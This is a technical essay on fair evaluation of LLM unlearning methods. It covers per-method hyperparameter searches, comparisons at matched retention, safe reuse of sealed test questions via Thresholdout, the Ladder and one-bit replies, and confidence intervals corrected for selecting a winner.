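Research on optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training, shows that a fair search can greatly reduce a new method's apparent advantage. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that proper tuning removed most of the speedups reported for newer ones over the standard AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternative was only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

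Older unlearning methods can catch up in the same way. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tuned two variants of gradient ascent that include a retain term. On Llama-2-7B, one or the other removed the most knowledge at each of three TOFU forget set sizes, ahead of NPO and RMU. But on the smaller Phi-1.5, NPO removed the most at one size and plain gradient ascent did at the other two.

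### Why identical settings don't help

When every method is given the same settings, the choice of settings can decide which one wins. Chew and colleagues compared RMU with KL minimization, which is gradient ascent plus a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retain data. They applied both to LLaVA with the same settings and scored each by its average retain score minus its average forget score on held-out examples. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU won clearly and KL minimization seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL minimization won by a wide margin.

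Researchers who reported only one of the two experiments would have drawn a confident conclusion about which method is better. Chew and colleagues list eight earlier benchmarks for image-and-text models, five of which used the same settings for every method.

Searching the same grid for both methods doesn't fully solve the problem. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) trained a small language model with two optimizers, Nesterov and Heavy Ball, ten times for each combination of optimizer and grid. Nesterov looked better when the grid had learning rates of 1, 5, 10 and so on up to 40, but Heavy Ball looked better when it had only 10, 20, 30 and 40. Both optimizers had the same number of tries in each comparison, so the reversal came from the choice of grid.

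### A separate search for each method

A better rule is to give each method its own search range and the same number of trials. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) does this for training algorithms. Submitters specify the range for their algorithm, which gets 20 trials on each task. The benchmark uses the median result of five independent searches, so one lucky search has little effect.

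The range can still be too narrow. Chew and colleagues searched separately for each method, but on each of their two models, six of the eight methods with a learning rate did best at one end of the range. KL minimization did best on LLaVA at 0.00005, the highest rate they tried. On Qwen they stopped at 0.00002, where it had almost no effect, so it may have ranked seventh of nine on that model only because the range ended too soon. Another method, which trains the model to say it doesn't know, unlearned fruits on Qwen only at the highest of four learning rates. When a method does best at the edge of a range, the team should extend the range before ranking it.

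Giving every method the same number of trials can also leave some better tuned than others. Inventors know from earlier experiments which settings work for their own method, as the round settings chosen for Yüce and colleagues' method suggested. A method with five settings needs more trials to cover its range than a method with one. Giving every method the same compute is no more neutral, because methods that use less compute per trial get more trials.

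The number of trials can determine which method looks better. Suppose method A's configurations average 40 percent forget accuracy, where lower is better, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and method B's average 38 percent with a standard deviation of 2. Ignoring measurement error, B is better if each method gets one or two trials, but A is better with three or more. After 200 trials, A's best configuration scores about 26 percent and B's about 32 or 33. A developer who can run only one trial is therefore better off with B, even though A is the better choice for a long search.

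### Expected best score for each number of trials

A team can show this by reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of trials, as *Show Your Work* (2019) recommends. This needs no new runs. If a random search gave scores $s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_B$, where lower is better, the average best score over all possible subsets of $n$ trials is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B-n+1} s_i\,\frac{\binom{B-i}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}.$$

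For example, if five trials give forget scores of 26, 30, 34, 41 and 45 percent, the expected best score is 35.2 percent for one trial, 30.3 for two, 28.0 for three and 26 for all five. Readers can then compare a baseline that has a single published run with the 35.2 percent expected from one trial instead of the 26 percent from all five.

The right-hand end of such a curve is unreliable because it depends on one or two lucky trials. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) studied this with two text classifiers. After 100 random trials each, one classifier was better at every number of trials. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 of these trials to see how often three ways of estimating the best score picked the wrong classifier.

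The curve also applies only when the trials are random draws from a stated range, not when the search uses earlier scores to choose the next setting. If the team computes the curve from the selection questions, it includes the selection gap. Applying the split-half method to each subset of trials would correct for this gap.

### Comparing methods at the same retention

A single score hides the trade-off between removal and retention. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, gradient ascent removed more knowledge while NPO preserved more, so neither was clearly better. They solve this by mixing each unlearned model with the original. If $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_u$ the unlearned ones, the mixture is

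$$(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_u.$$

The comparison uses the largest $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that preserves a chosen share of the original retention score, then measures how much knowledge the mixed models have lost. In this example, NPO did better.

Tuning is another way to match retention, but small changes in settings had large and uneven effects, and even intensive tuning often failed to restore enough retention. Mixing changes the scores smoothly and requires no further unlearning runs.

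Later work has used the calibration. *GRU* (2025), which shares two authors with the original work, compares methods at 85, 90 and 95 percent of the original retention. Using several levels is sensible because the best method at 95 percent may not be the best at 85. *Compared to What?* (2026) matches models by checking each one every 20 or 40 steps and keeping the first checkpoint that falls within a band fixed before the reported runs, rather than by mixing weights. It separately reports some NPO models selected under a looser limit.

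In practice, retention is matched only approximately. When Wang and colleagues removed a tenth of TOFU from Llama-2-7B, their calibrated gradient-ascent model kept 85 percent of the original retention score and their RMU model kept 95 percent, so gradient ascent was allowed to do more damage. Choosing $\alpha$ with the retain questions also introduces some selection on those questions, as any retention floor does.

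Mixing can also bring back the unlearned knowledge. On Phi-1.5, one method that trains refusals scored 0.600 for extraction strength on the smallest forget set after calibration, slightly above the original model's 0.597. Calibration also evaluates a blend that the method's inventors may not have intended to release. It can't be applied to output filters, because they leave the weights unchanged.

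Dorna and colleagues criticise the calibration for relying on extraction strength alone. That metric doesn't penalise a model for forgetting more than a retrained model would, or for writing nonsense about the forget topic.

### Publishing the whole sweep

A team can plot removal against retention for every configuration instead of choosing one retention level. The best trade-offs form a curve, and readers can choose the point that suits them. *Forget What Comes Next* compares methods this way in eight settings and ranks them by the area under the curve, because a single checkpoint shows only one point of a method's trade-off. The paper's own method did best on average by that measure.

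Adding a configuration can push such a curve outwards but never inwards, so a method with more trials still has an advantage. Part of that advantage is luck, since the points on the curve are the ones with the best measured scores. The split-half method can reduce this luck here too. Good results at retention levels that nobody would accept can also increase the area.

The configurations behind the curve are also worth publishing. Chew and colleagues plotted every configuration they tried on LLaVA, and many damaged retained knowledge as much as the knowledge they were meant to remove. Such a plot shows readers whether a method works over a wide range of settings or only a narrow one.

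### A search with hundreds of trials

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a separate, thorough automated search for each method they compared. Their own method, MUDMAN, blocks any weight update for which the unlearning gradient and the retain gradient have opposite signs. They compared it with versions that each lacked one component and with an earlier method called TAR.

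Every trial had an unlearning stage and a fixed retraining stage on the forget data, and only the score after retraining counted. Trials were rejected if the retain loss rose by more than a set amount. The number of forward and backward passes was fixed so that all methods used about the same compute. The searches were also checked to make sure that they had converged and that the best settings weren't at the edge of the range.

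| Experiment | Trials per search | Hours per search on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 500 | 7 |
| SmolLM-135M | 500 | 9 |
| pythia-14m | 800 | 4 |
| WMDP biology, Llama-3.2-1B | 300 | 20 |

A comparison took five searches, which came to about 100 GPU-hours for WMDP. To limit the compute, only two learning rates were tuned in the WMDP experiment, and the other settings were based on earlier searches.

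This design prevents a new method from winning against an untuned baseline. Scoring after retraining also stops the search from favouring configurations that merely hide knowledge from ordinary questions. Sondej and colleagues report the average of the last 30 valid trials (60 for WMDP) rather than the best trial, so a single lucky run has little influence.

However, after a search this large, the test questions no longer provide an independent test. The WMDP searches were designed to minimise accuracy on the same 1,273 biology questions used for the paper's reported results, and each search used earlier scores to choose new settings. Averaging the last trials reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but not the effect of choosing settings that happen to suit those questions. The standard errors, which are calculated from the spread among these trials, don't include the uncertainty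 from that choice either.

If tuning makes every method look better by the same amount, the ranking can still be right, but the scores will be wrong. Two methods with a true accuracy of 27 percent could both score 23.6 percent, as in the earlier WMDP example, and seem to have removed everything the test measures. A safety team that needs to know whether the knowledge is gone would still need sealed questions.

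The search also tunes against retraining, and Sondej and colleagues list their reliance on this one recovery test as a limitation. Another limitation is that they simplified TAR by leaving out its initial noise stage so that it would fit into the same training loop. Their reported 40 percent improvement is therefore over a well-tuned but incomplete version of TAR.

### How OpenUnlearning ranked its methods

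Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU's largest forget set with a 1-billion-parameter model. They state that each method got 27 trials, but the grids they list contain 20 to 27 configurations. The difference matters little, since going from 20 to 27 trials improves the expected best score by only about 0.13 standard deviations.

The search objective mattered far more. The search selected configurations by the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score, which is low if either score is low. The final ranking added a privacy score, which measures how closely the model resembles a retrained one under membership attacks. The search omitted this score because computing it requires a retrained model.

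| Method | Configurations in grid | Final score, with privacy | Score without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 24 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 27 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 27 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 27 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 27 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 27 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 20 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Gradient difference moves from last to first when privacy is left out, and SimNPO falls from first to sixth. Gradient difference had a forgetting score of 0.97, compared with 0.31 for the retrained model. The formula used in the search would give the retrained model only about 0.47, so the search rewarded methods for forgetting much more than they should.

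The final ranking then penalised them for it. A gentler configuration of gradient difference might have had a much better privacy score, but the search objective didn't reward that. The method's last place therefore partly reflects how the search was set up. The order of SimNPO and RMU isn't reliable either, because their scores are close and Dorna and colleagues give no uncertainty for them.

They acknowledge that different ranking schemes can give very different results, and say that finding the ideal procedure was beyond their scope. They also want the comparison extended to more methods and more realistic tasks. Others can use the released checkpoints to test whether a different selection rule would change how the methods rank.

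## Consulting a held-out set more than once

A team that scores one frozen configuration on its sealed questions gets an unbiased result. If it dislikes the result, changes the method, and scores the same questions again, they become selection questions. Writing new questions takes a lot of work, so researchers in adaptive data analysis have looked for ways to reuse a held-out set safely. Their central idea is that the set stays valid as long as each reported result reveals very little about its individual items.

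### Counting the possible replies

Suppose a custodian keeps $n$ sealed questions and answers a team's queries only with yes or no. If the team picks a model without knowing anything about these questions, the model's measured accuracy is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$.

After ten replies there are 1,024 possible histories. In principle, someone could work out in advance which model the team would submit after each one, which gives a fixed list of 1,024 models. The team's next model may depend on every earlier reply, but it must be on that list. The chance that any model on the list is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most 1,024 times the chance for one.

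Dwork and colleagues prove this in a general form. Suppose that any choice fixed in advance goes wrong with probability at most $\beta$. If the replies can take $N$ different forms, a choice that depends on them goes wrong with probability at most $N\beta$. They call this the description-length approach, because $\log_2 N$ is the number of bits needed to write the replies. Arora and Zhang's bound, described earlier, counts the bits needed to describe a model, whereas this one counts the bits the team receives.

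An exact score carries much more information about the held-out set than a yes-or-no answer. A score on 637 questions has 638 possible values, so there are about $10^{28}$ possible sequences of ten scores, compared with 1,024 sequences of ten yes-or-no answers.

### Thresholdout and differential privacy

Thresholdout, from the same paper by Dwork and colleagues, does give numerical answers. It compares two sets of data, which for an unlearning team would be the selection questions and the sealed ones:

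1. The team submits a model, and the custodian computes its score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold $T$, with some random noise added to the threshold, the reply is the selection score. The team knew that score already, so it learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the reply is the sealed score plus noise, and the custodian subtracts one from a budget $B$.
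4. When the budget reaches zero, the custodian stops answering.

The guarantee covers up to $m$ queries. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer given before the budget runs out is within $\tau$ of the true value, provided that $n$ is at least a constant times

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\left(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\right)}\right\}.$$

The number of queries appears only inside logarithms, so a team can make a great many queries as long as its selection scores are rarely misleading.

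However, the constant is so large that for 50 queries, a budget of 7, 95 percent confidence and an error of 5 points, the theorem requires about 36 million sealed questions. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use. They used looser settings in the coin-toss simulation described earlier, and Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting with 10,000 held-out examples. When they made 20 of the 10,000 attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

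With smaller sets, even looser settings can use up some of the budget when there is no overfitting. If a team splits WMDP's biology questions in half, a model with an expected accuracy of 27 percent on both halves will show a difference of more than 4 points between them about 11 percent of the time. Each such difference would exceed a 4-point threshold and count against the budget. If one half happens to be harder for every configuration, nearly every query could count against it.

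The noise in Thresholdout provides differential privacy, which researchers first developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing any one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Here the records are sealed questions. If replacing one question hardly affects the replies, it hardly affects what the team does next, so the team can't have fitted its method to that question.

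Two properties make this useful for repeated queries. Further processing does not weaken the privacy, so the team's next configuration is as private as the replies it used. Privacy losses also add up, so seven replies that are each $\varepsilon$-private are together at worst $7\varepsilon$-private. If everything the team has learned is $\tau$-private, the chance that the sealed score overstates its chosen model's performance by $\tau$ or more is at most $3e^{-\tau^2 n}$. For a model chosen in advance, the limit would be $e^{-2\tau^2 n}$.

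A simpler scheme adds independent noise to every answer. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork and colleagues show that the number of held-out questions it requires grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, whereas using fresh questions for each query would make the requirement grow in direct proportion. But the noise is large when the set is small. One question can change an average over $n$ questions by up to $1/n$, so the standard method adds noise with a typical size of $1/(n\varepsilon)$. To keep the total $\varepsilon$ for seven answers within 0.05, each answer can use an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.007. The noise in each answer is then about 3 percentage points with 5,000 questions and 22 with 637.

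Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that such worst-case guarantees are often weaker than those from splitting the data and using a fresh piece for each query. In their alternative, Guess and Check, the analyst proposes an answer and an error margin. The custodian confirms the proposal if the held-out data support it. Otherwise the custodian returns a rounded held-out score, and later proposals need wider margins to be confirmed.

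This relies on ordinary analysts overfitting less than an attacker would. In their simulations, it answered roughly 100 times as many queries as the best worst-case guarantee allowed, and it beat splitting once the data set had about 2,000 items. WMDP has fewer biology questions than that (1,273), and splitting them isn't a good option either, since 50 queries would leave about 25 questions for each.

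*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta et al., 2021) also uses differential privacy, but for a different problem. In its setting, people decide whether to request deletion after seeing what earlier models produced, so the deletion requests are adaptive rather than the analyst's choices. The intended guarantee is that the data are still properly deleted, which has no bearing on whether a reused test score is still valid.

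### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contest leaderboards, where only the best score so far matters. For unlearning, the custodian keeps the lowest forget score so far. If a new model beats it by more than a step $\eta$, the custodian reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise the custodian repeats the old best score, so the team can't tell how far the new model fell short.

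The Ladder needs no limit on submissions. The best score can improve by $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times, so even a long history consists mostly of repeated replies and has a short description. Counting the histories gives the guarantee. After $t$ submissions, the reported best is within $\varepsilon+\eta$ of the true best, except with probability at most

$$\exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\ln\tfrac{4t}{\eta} + 1\right).$$

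A smaller step makes the reply more precise but allows more histories. With the best choice of step, the error after 50 submissions is at most about 18 points with 5,000 questions and 29 points with 1,273, at 95 percent confidence. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of questions. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved this rate to $n^{-0.4}$ with a randomized version, which is still slower than the $n^{-1/2}$ rate for an ordinary average.

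The Ladder performs much better in practice than these limits suggest. Blum and Hardt also give a version with no step to choose, which requires an improvement of at least $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the new model and the current best. If the two unlearned models differ on 50 of 1,273 questions, the new one must get at least 8 fewer right. Blum and Hardt describe this test as a heuristic because it doesn't correct for adaptive choices or the number of tests.

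Under the random-guess attack described earlier, the Ladder's reported score was off by only about as much as the best of an equal number of random answer sheets would be. On the real Kaggle submissions, it gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method, with a few entries in the top ten moving by one or two places. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse often does little harm partly because people who check only whether a new model clearly beats the old one are, in effect, already using the Ladder.

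The guarantee assumes that each team has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Research groups that read each other's results on the same benchmark are similar to one participant with several accounts, because each group can build on the others' results.

### One bit per query

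Bertran and colleagues reduce the reply to a single bit, so the team learns only whether the new model beat the best so far. They set a maximum number of queries $T$ and a maximum number of improvements $K$ in advance, and the process ends when either is reached.

The team's position at the $j$-th improvement depends only on when the improvements occurred. The first model always counts as one, since there is nothing yet to beat, so at most $\binom{T-1}{j-1}$ histories lead to the $j$-th. If the allowed failure probability $\delta$ is shared equally among the $K$ improvements, the accuracy at the $j$-th is off by at most

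$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2K\binom{T-1}{j-1}/\delta\right)}{2n}}.$$

With 50 queries and 7 improvements, about 14 million histories, or $\binom{49}{6}$, lead to the last improvement. At 95 percent confidence, the logarithm is then 22.1. The table gives the half-width in percentage points.

| Sealed questions | First improvement | Fourth | Seventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.8 | 27.8 | 33.2 |
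| 200 | 11.9 | 19.7 | 23.5 |
| 637 (half of WMDP's biology questions) | 6.7 | 11.0 | 13.2 |
| 1,273 (all of them) | 4.7 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |

A model with a measured accuracy of 27 percent on 637 questions could therefore have a true accuracy of 40 percent. If the model started at 64 percent, this result is enough to show that it has lost much of the knowledge, but not that it is close to guessing.

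Bertran and colleagues also give a formula that produces a narrower range for right-or-wrong scores, which helps most when accuracy is near 0 or 100 percent. It roughly halves the width of the range at 94 percent accuracy but helps little at 27 percent, where the range is still about 16.5 to 39.6 percent.

The extra width comes from adapting. By the same inequality, one frozen model scored once on 637 questions has a half-width of 5.4 points. If the team fixes 50 configurations in advance and scores them all, the half-width is 7.7 points, compared with 13.2 for the one-bit ladder. A team with a set this small should do its adaptive search on selection questions and use the sealed set once.

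Larger sets would change that advice. A half-width of 5 points at the seventh improvement requires about 4,400 sealed questions, and a half-width of 2 points requires about 27,600. WMDP's questions cost about $48 each, so at that rate the two sets would cost about $210,000 and $1.3 million.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On all eight tasks, agents that received only one bit per query did at least as well on separate holdout data as agents that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, the tighter bounds ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

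But those validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the agents often chose between strategies with clearly different results. Unlearning configurations that score near chance may differ by less than the noise. If 50 equally good configurations arrive in random order, luck alone will produce a new best score about 4.5 times on average, using up most of a budget of seven.

### Asking about removal and retention together

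A plain one-bit ladder tracks only one score, but an unlearning query involves two. A single one-bit reply can cover both, because the counting argument works for any yes-or-no question about the held-out data. Dwork and colleagues prove this for a procedure called SparseValidate, which accepts any such question but limits how many can be asked and how many can get a yes.

A version for unlearning could work like this:

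1. Before the first query, the team writes down a retention floor, a minimum improvement in removal and the two budgets.
2. The custodian records the original model's score on the sealed forget questions as the score to beat.
3. For each submitted model, the reply is yes only if its retention score is above the floor and its forget score beats the record by the minimum improvement. Otherwise it is no.
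4. After a yes, the custodian updates the record. For four-option questions, any forget score below 25 percent counts as 25, so a model can't improve by avoiding right answers.
5. When a budget runs out or the team decides to stop, the custodian releases both actual scores for the last accepted model.

The minimum improvement protects the budget from tiny lucky gains and doesn't affect the count. Two other changes do. The first model can fail the retention floor, so its reply is no longer certain, and the number of histories becomes $\binom{T}{j}$. The guarantee must also hold for both scores at once, which doubles the chance of failure. The half-width for a score on $n$ questions is then

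$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(4K\binom{T}{j}/\delta\right)}{2n}}.$$

With 50 queries, 7 acceptances and 95 percent confidence, this gives a half-width of 13.9 points for removal on 637 forget questions, or 5.0 points on 5,000. If the team seals half of MMLU, about 7,000 questions, the half-width for retention is 4.2 points. A model that just meets a floor of 55 percent could have a true accuracy as low as 50.8 percent, so the team should set the floor about 4 points above the lowest retention it would accept.

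The team will probably want to know why a model failed. If every rejection also reveals whether retention was the problem, each of up to 43 rejections can take two forms, and the half-width for removal on 637 questions rises to about 20 points. It is better to diagnose failures on the selection questions, which the team can inspect freely.

### A fixed pass mark

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, propose an arrangement that needs less held-out data when a team wants only one good model. The custodian tests each submission against a fixed standard and reports only whether it passed. The team may revise its method after each failure, but stops once a small number $k$ of submissions have passed. If a bad model passes any single test with probability at most $p$, the probability of accepting a bad model in $s$ attempts is at most $s^k p$.

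With $k=1$ the limit is $sp$, the same as for a list of $s$ models fixed in advance. Every reply before the last is a fail, so the team could in theory have written the list beforehand by assuming that each attempt would fail. Fifty attempts produce 50 candidate models, while the one-bit ladder has 14 million histories.

Suppose a team wants to show that a model's true accuracy is below 32 percent. With 50 attempts and an overall error rate of 5 percent, each test can wrongly pass a model at most once in 1,000 times. On 637 questions, a model would pass only if it scored about 26 percent or lower. A model at chance would do so about three times in four, so the standard is strict but attainable. If the team wanted to keep testing until it accepted a second model, the formula would require a score of about 24 percent, which is below chance.

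The same reply can also cover retention, so that a model is accepted only if it passes a similar test on that measure too. This doesn't increase the chance of a false acceptance, because a model that is bad on either measure would still have to pass that measure's test by luck.

A passing score is partly the result of selection, so the team shouldn't report it as an estimate of accuracy. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small held-out set for the final numbers. They also propose that journals keep the held-out data and do the testing. A benchmark's maintainers could do the same.

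### What has to be counted

These guarantees hold only if the formula accounts for everything the team learns from the sealed set. Every submitted model counts as a query, including a debugging run, a colleague's quick check or a rerun with a new seed. A breakdown by subject, a list of missed questions or a custodian's remark that a model came close is an additional reply, so more histories are possible than the formula assumes.

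Bertran and colleagues stress that the budgets must be fixed before the first query. A team that sees its results and then chooses the values of $T$ and $K$ that give the narrowest interval no longer has a valid bound. A team can stop early, because the one-bit bound covers all the improvements at once, but it can't ask for more queries after the budget has run out.

Releasing exact scores at the end is also fine, but only if tuning stops there. A new project that starts from the accepted model depends on all the replies used to tune that model. The guarantee covers only the submitted model, not a rerun with a new seed.

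### Where the guarantees stop

Steinke and Ullman's *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient method can stay accurate for every possible series of more than about $n^2$ adaptive queries. This bound is nearly optimal. Slower methods can answer far more queries but take too long to be practical. The Ladder avoids the limit because it doesn't have to score every model. *Climbing a shaky ladder* points out that hyperparameter tuning and even early stopping can take the same form.

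This limit hardly matters for unlearning teams, because with 637 questions, $n^2$ is about 400,000, and few teams would submit that many models. The size of the sampling error limits them instead. Blum and Hardt prove that even for a fixed list of $k$ models, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than $\sqrt{\log k/n}$.

Dependence between questions is a more practical problem, because the half-widths above assume independent items and are too narrow when questions fall into related groups. The counting argument works for any data, so an evaluator can keep it and treat each group as one item. If a team seals the questions about half of RWKU's 200 people, it has over 6,000 questions but only 100 groups, and the one-bit bound at the seventh improvement is 33 points. Privacy-based guarantees also extend to dependent data, but Dwork and colleagues' general result requires a total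 privacy loss of about $\tau^2$ instead of $\tau$, which means 20 times as much noise for an error of 5 points.

Nobody can control access to questions already public. A team can hold out half of WMDP's biology questions from its own tuning, but the bound on overfitting then covers only the team's own search, not the earlier work behind a borrowed method such as RMU. Kaggle can publish its test inputs because contestants don't know the labels, but hiding only the answers would give little protection in unlearning, since anyone who can see the questions can build a filter that matches their format or look up the answers. For the test to be valid, its custodian therefore needs new questions that the team has never seen.

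An AI agent that tunes the method may also have seen the questions already. If its training data included WMDP, it can draw on the sealed half without sending a query. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own experiments. They don't consider the question settled, although their agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, which suggests that the agents weren't relying on memorised test data.

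The model being unlearned can cause a similar problem. If it memorised sealed questions along with their answers, its score on them may differ from its score on fresh questions about the same facts, whatever the team does. Comparing the original model's scores on the sealed questions and on newly written ones would help to show this. The safest way to avoid both problems is to write the sealed set after the training data for the agent and the target model has been collected.

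## Stating the uncertainty of a selected result

A team without sealed questions has only the scores it used to choose its configuration. Those scores can still support a claim if their uncertainty intervals account for that selection.

Suppose a team reports a forget accuracy of 28 percent on 637 four-option questions, half of WMDP's biology set. The standard error is 1.8 points, so the ordinary 95 percent interval runs from 24.5 to 31.5 percent. Before starting, the team committed to passing a model only if the whole interval was below 32 percent. This model meets that criterion, but whether it should pass depends on how the team chose it.

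### Why the ordinary interval fails

An ordinary 95 percent interval contains the true accuracy 95 percent of the time if the team picks the configuration before seeing any scores. It misses when the measured score is more than 1.96 standard errors too low or too high. Choosing the lowest score makes a large downward error more likely. If $k$ configurations are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's interval contains the truth with probability

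$$0.975^k - 0.025^k.$$

The first term is the chance that no score is far too low. The second is the chance that every score is far too high, because the lowest score can be far too high only if all the others are too.

With two configurations, coverage is still exactly 95 percent, but nearly all the misses now make the model look better than it is. Coverage falls to 92.7 percent with three configurations, 77.6 percent with 10 and 0.6 percent with 200. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) studies this problem for choices such as which job-training program to fund. Its calculations show the same pattern, with reasonable coverage for two options and much worse coverage for 10 or 50.

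Like the selection gap, the problem shrinks when one candidate is clearly best. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated ordinary 90 percent intervals around a winner. The intervals contained the true value 0.85 percent of the time when the candidates didn't really differ, 77.9 percent when they differed moderately and 88.8 percent when they differed a lot.

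### A fresh sample

The simplest remedy is to score the selected method once, without further changes, on questions the team has not seen, and to report that score with an ordinary confidence interval in place of the 28 percent. This works however the team searched for the method, as long as the new questions come from the same source as the old ones.

With another 637 questions, the half-width is again about 3.5 points, so the model passes if it gets at most 181 right, or 28.4 percent. A model with a true accuracy of 28 percent would pass only about three times in five. A good model can therefore easily fail, and only more questions would make that less likely.

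If the team has only the original 637 questions, it can choose on one half and test on the other, but the half-width then grows to 4.9 points. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, show that splitting also wastes information, because the choice usually doesn't use all the information in the selection half. With their alternative, data carving, the team would choose on one part of the data and then analyse all of it, adjusting for the choice. This gives more precise results, but Neufeld and colleagues note that software for it is not readily available.

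### Intervals valid for every candidate at once

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, widen the intervals for all candidates until there is a 95 percent chance that every one of them is right. The winner's interval is then right at least as often, however the team picked it. The multiplier is the smallest $K$ for which

$$\Pr\left[\max_c \frac{|\text{error}_c|}{\sigma_c} \le K\right] \ge 0.95,$$

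where $c$ runs over the candidates and $\sigma_c$ is the standard error of each. This works because the winner's error can't be larger than the largest error of all.

Berk and colleagues developed the method for linear regression, where analysts choose which variables to keep, and they assume normal errors with equal variance. For a list of $k$ scores, the Bonferroni correction is easier. It divides the 5 percent chance of error equally among the candidates. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it stays valid however the candidates' errors are related.

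| Candidates | Multiplier | Half-width | Interval around 28% | Entirely below 32%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 1.96 | 3.5 points | 24.5 to 31.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.39 | 4.3 | 23.7 to 32.3 | No |
| 200 | 3.66 | 6.6 | 21.4 to 34.6 | No |

Even the widest interval is far below the original score of 64 percent, but its upper end is almost 10 points above chance. With three candidates, the model would pass under a one-sided limit, which bounds the true accuracy only from above and would be 31.8 percent. The team therefore has to choose between one-sided and two-sided limits before it sees the scores.

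The Bonferroni interval is narrower than the one from splitting the questions in half when there are up to eight candidates, and wider when there are nine or more.

The corrected interval is wider than necessary when most candidates had no real chance of being selected. Zrnic and Fithian's "zoom correction" allocates little of the error allowance to candidates far behind the winner. Suppose three of the 200 configurations scored near 28 percent and the other 197 scored about 60 percent because they had hardly unlearned anything. The half-width would then be about 4.3 points, as if there had been only three candidates. This narrowing requires a large gap between the winner and most other candidates. If the other 197 had scored 45 percent, the upper limit would still be 34.6 percent.

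On average, a simultaneous interval contains the true value at least at its stated rate, but it can fall below that rate when the team picks the wrong candidate. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one good candidate among many equally poor ones, using Bonferroni intervals with a stated rate of 90 percent. These intervals contained the true value 98.3 percent of the time overall. When a poor candidate won by luck, they did so only 81.1 percent of the time, and ordinary intervals never did.

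### Intervals conditional on the selection

Fithian and colleagues want the stated error rate to hold among the cases where the team made the same choice. Their principle is that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked."

Researchers might, for example, measure many effects and test only those more than one standard error from zero. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level then wrongly finds an effect in 16 percent of the tests where there is none. To bring that rate back to 5 percent, the researchers must raise the cut-off from 1.96 standard errors to 2.41.

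The method requires a mathematical description of the selection rule. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013) gives one for the lasso, a regression method that drops weak predictors. The lasso selects a particular set of predictors, with particular coefficient signs, exactly when the data satisfy a list of linear inequalities. If the data are normally distributed, an analyst can then calculate the exact distribution of an estimate among all datasets that satisfy those inequalities.

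Selecting the lowest of 200 scores can also be written as a list of inequalities, and requiring a minimum retention score adds more. But if a researcher rejected some models because their answers looked odd, nobody can write down the inequalities for that choice.

### Inference on winners

Andrews and colleagues apply the conditional approach to the best of several candidates. When the errors are independent, it works like this for forget accuracy:

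1. Take the winner's score $y$, its standard error $\sigma$ and the runner-up's score $l$.
2. For a possible true accuracy $\mu$, calculate how likely a winning score of $y$ or lower would be, given that it had to be below $l$:

$$F(\mu)=\frac{\Phi\left((y-\mu)/\sigma\right)}{\Phi\left((l-\mu)/\sigma\right)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

3. The 95 percent interval contains every $\mu$ for which $F(\mu)$ is between 0.025 and 0.975. The $\mu$ that gives 0.5 is a corrected estimate, as likely to be too high as too low.

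Scores on the same questions have correlated errors, so the calculation also needs their covariances, which a team can estimate from its saved answers.

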